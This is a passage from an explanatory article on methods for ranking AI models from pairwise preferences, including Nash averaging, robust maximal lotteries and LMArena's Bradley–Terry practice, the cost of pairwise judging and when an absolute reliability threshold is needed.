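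On each task, the Borda count gives a system one point for every system ranked below it. Here a system's total points equal its number of wins, so the Borda count ranks B first, as the Bradley–Terry model does. The two methods can differ when some pairs are compared more often than others.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to stop copies of one system from distorting the ratings. In the game it uses, two people each pick a system, and the payoff is the log-odds that the first system beats the second. The method finds a mix of systems that no other choice beats on average, taking the most even mix if there are several. Each system's Nash average is its average log-odds against that mix.

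Suppose two rock players, a paper player and a scissors player win nearly all the matches they should. The mix contains one third paper, one third scissors and one sixth of each rock player, so all four have a Nash average of 0. Adding the second rock player therefore doesn't change the ratings, whereas under Elo it puts paper ahead.

Nash averaging gives every system a score, but the score may be uninformative for systems outside the mix. In the game where A beats both B and C 51% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, the mix contains only A. Scores therefore depend only on results against A, so B and C both score ln(0.49/0.51), or −0.04, even though B almost always beats C.

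### Robust maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a similar mix, usually computed from the margins of victory instead of the log-odds. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* shows that such a lottery can change abruptly when the makeup of the voters changes. In its example, English and Spanish speakers both prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, but English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3, while Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. Each preference has an 80% majority within its group.

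A small change in the voter population can greatly change the lottery's probabilities. If 51% of the voters are English speakers, model 1 beats both rivals in the pooled votes, and the lottery always picks it. If 49% are, the pooled votes form a cycle, and the lottery picks models 1 and 3 about 49.5% of the time each.

A robust lottery aims for the highest guaranteed win rate over a range of possible populations. The evaluator chooses how far the groups' shares may differ from those in the data. If any shares are possible, the lottery has to do as well as it can within every group. The table shows the lowest win rate that each choice would have in either group, against whichever model is hardest to beat:

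| Choice | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery, 51% English speakers | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Maximal lottery, 49% English speakers | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | 35% |
| Robust lottery | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 40% |

No lottery can guarantee more than 50%, because its opponent could use the same lottery. The robust lottery comes closest. It picks model 2 a third of the time because model 2 beats model 3 in both groups, which protects the lottery against a strong rival. But both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 by 80% to 20%, so a user who gets model 2 would probably have preferred model 1.

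On votes from LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called, the ordinary maximal lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its choices among four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, the robust lottery raised the win rate in the worst-performing language group and slightly lowered it in the best-performing one. The gap between win rates on the original and held-back votes also shrank, from about 6% to 2%. The researchers found a similar pattern in another dataset, where they grouped people by ethnicity.

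An evaluator can add limits to the calculation, such as a maximum average cost per request. The resulting lottery suits a company that can offer several models, but it works less well for a leaderboard because it doesn't rank the models it leaves out. When the ordinary lottery always picks Gemini 2.5 Pro, the developer of the tenth-best model learns only that its model wasn't chosen and can't tell whether a new version has moved up. The paper says that its method doesn't directly provide a leaderboard and cites *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* for a way to extend lotteries to a ranking.

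### Groups and tasks behind a pooled ranking

The robust lottery requires the evaluator to divide the votes into groups first, which can itself be informative. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how often two different language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, would prefer different models. For the five most disputed pairs, the groups would disagree 42% to 47% of the time. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more popular than Opus 4 Thinking in languages other than English, although Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall.

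Preferences also vary by task. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 LMArena votes on 53 models into 53 categories by the topic of the prompt. The correlation between a category's ranking and the overall ranking was over 0.93 for questions about home maintenance, but only 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for processing and analysing data. None of the eight Claude models was in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing.

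Some of this variation is due to chance, because each category contains only a fraction of the votes. But chance is unlikely to explain the largest differences. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30.

The overall ranking depends on what visitors ask. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software, so programmers' needs strongly influenced the result. Over 1,000 prompts were greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases, although the answers often hardly differed. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose the categories that matter to them and weight each one. The tool still ranks the models by a single number, but it uses these weights instead of the visitors' mix of prompts.

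More detailed results need more votes. Fifty-three models form 1,378 pairs, so the dataset has about 98 votes per pair on average. If the votes were spread evenly over the 53 categories, each pair would have fewer than two per category. That is far too few to show which model in a pair is better at data processing, let alone whether there are cycles. A score for each model within a category needs much less data, because it pools that model's results against all opponents. Even someone who believes that pairwise preferences capture more than scores may therefore have to use scores.

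### Arena's current practice

The *FAQ* of Arena (LMArena until January 2026) states that the site still converts votes into Bradley–Terry scores because the method is well established, quick to compute and easy to extend. One extension adjusts for the style of the answers.

According to an older LMArena policy, the site shows public models more often if their scores are high or uncertain. The operators weight the votes differently to compensate, and say that the scores therefore remain "unbiased". When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit exactly, an uneven schedule affects the scores. Weighting can remove that effect, but not the effect of which models are on the site, as the five-task example shows, or of who votes and what they ask.

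Arena now also publishes a rank spread, which is the range from the best to the worst rank a model could hold, given the uncertainty in the scores. Suppose the confidence intervals for three models are 1462 to 1470, 1455 to 1465, and 1448 to 1457. The second model's interval overlaps both of the others, so its spread is 1 to 3. The first model's spread is 1 to 2, and the third's is 2 to 3. Rank spreads show uncertainty that a bare list of ranks leaves out, but they cover only uncertainty in the overall scores, so a model with a narrow spread around 19th place can still be the best at mathematics.

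Arena's leaderboard lists only models that are generally available to the public, according to its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026. Arena publishes its ranking code and has kept a public record of changes to its method since July 2025. It releases only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can check the method on real data but can't recalculate the full leaderboard.

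### The cost of comparing every pair

With m systems and n test items, scoring every output takes m × n judgments. Comparing every pair takes n × m(m − 1)/2, which is (m − 1)/2 times as many. In Levtsov and Ustalov's study, nine toxicity models each classified 63,812 comments, giving 574,308 outputs to score or 2,297,232 pairs to compare. With 53 systems, comparing every pair would take 26 times as many judgments as scoring.

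The extra judgments take almost no time or computation if a fixed rule makes them from logs. Running the systems takes much more, but an evaluator has to run each system on each task only once, whether a metric or a preference function processes the results. The number of judgments matters when people or model judges make them. At the speeds Carterette and colleagues measured, comparing all pairs takes longer than grading each system separately if there are six or more systems.

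Evaluators rarely need every comparison. Levtsov and Ustalov sampled 12 × m × log(m) comparisons for each pair of models and found that this gave stable rankings. With nine models and natural logarithms, that is about 237 per pair, or roughly 8,500 in total, less than 0.4% of all possible comparisons. But evaluators can also sample when scoring, and the same number of judgments would give about 950 scores per model, so this result isn't evidence that comparisons take less work than scores. Levtsov and Ustalov needed more comparisons to get a stable ranking when many ended in ties.

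Adding a tenth model would require 63,812 new scores, or 574,308 comparisons if the evaluator compared it with all nine existing models on every comment. Comparing each model only with one fixed baseline would reduce the number of new comparisons to 63,812, but Xu and colleagues found that the choice of baseline can change the ranking.

### Decisions that need an absolute level

Suppose a company will release a software agent only if it fails on fewer than 1% of its tasks. Comparing candidate agents with one another can't show whether any of them meets this requirement, so the company has to test an agent against the requirement. If the agent completes 299 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is below 1%.

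Comparing a candidate with a reference system can help if the company already knows how reliable the reference is. If the reference completes 97% of the tasks, and the candidate's average preference over it is 0.025 when only success counts, the candidate completes 99.5%. This calculation works only if the comparison measures the quality the company requires. If the comparison also rewards speed, a quicker agent can win while completing fewer tasks, as in Diaz's five-task case.

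The reference also has to stay fixed. Suppose a developer compares each new version only with the one before it and releases it unless it is significantly worse. With 1,000 comparisons, a version that wins 48% of the time would pass, because two equally good systems could easily produce that result by chance. If this happened ten times in a row and the Bradley–Terry model held, the tenth new version would beat the original only about 31% of the time. Comparing every version with the original would reveal the decline.

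Votes on answers can't replace a test of whether the answers are right. Jung and colleagues examined 2,143 votes on mathematical problems with a definite answer, using two language models to check the responses. When exactly one response was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. When both were correct, voters still picked a winner in 56% of cases, apparently judging by the explanations. The voters' favourite model in mathematics, minimax-m1, ranked fourth in accuracy.

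Arena's "both bad" votes are a kind of absolute judgment. Jung and colleagues count these votes together with ties, which make up 27.5% of the total. Publishing how often each model receives this verdict would give readers some idea of its absolute performance. But a bad answer counts only if the opponent's answer is also bad, so a poor model would look better if it usually faced strong opponents. Asking voters whether each answer is acceptable would avoid this problem, and the site could still ask which answer they preferred.
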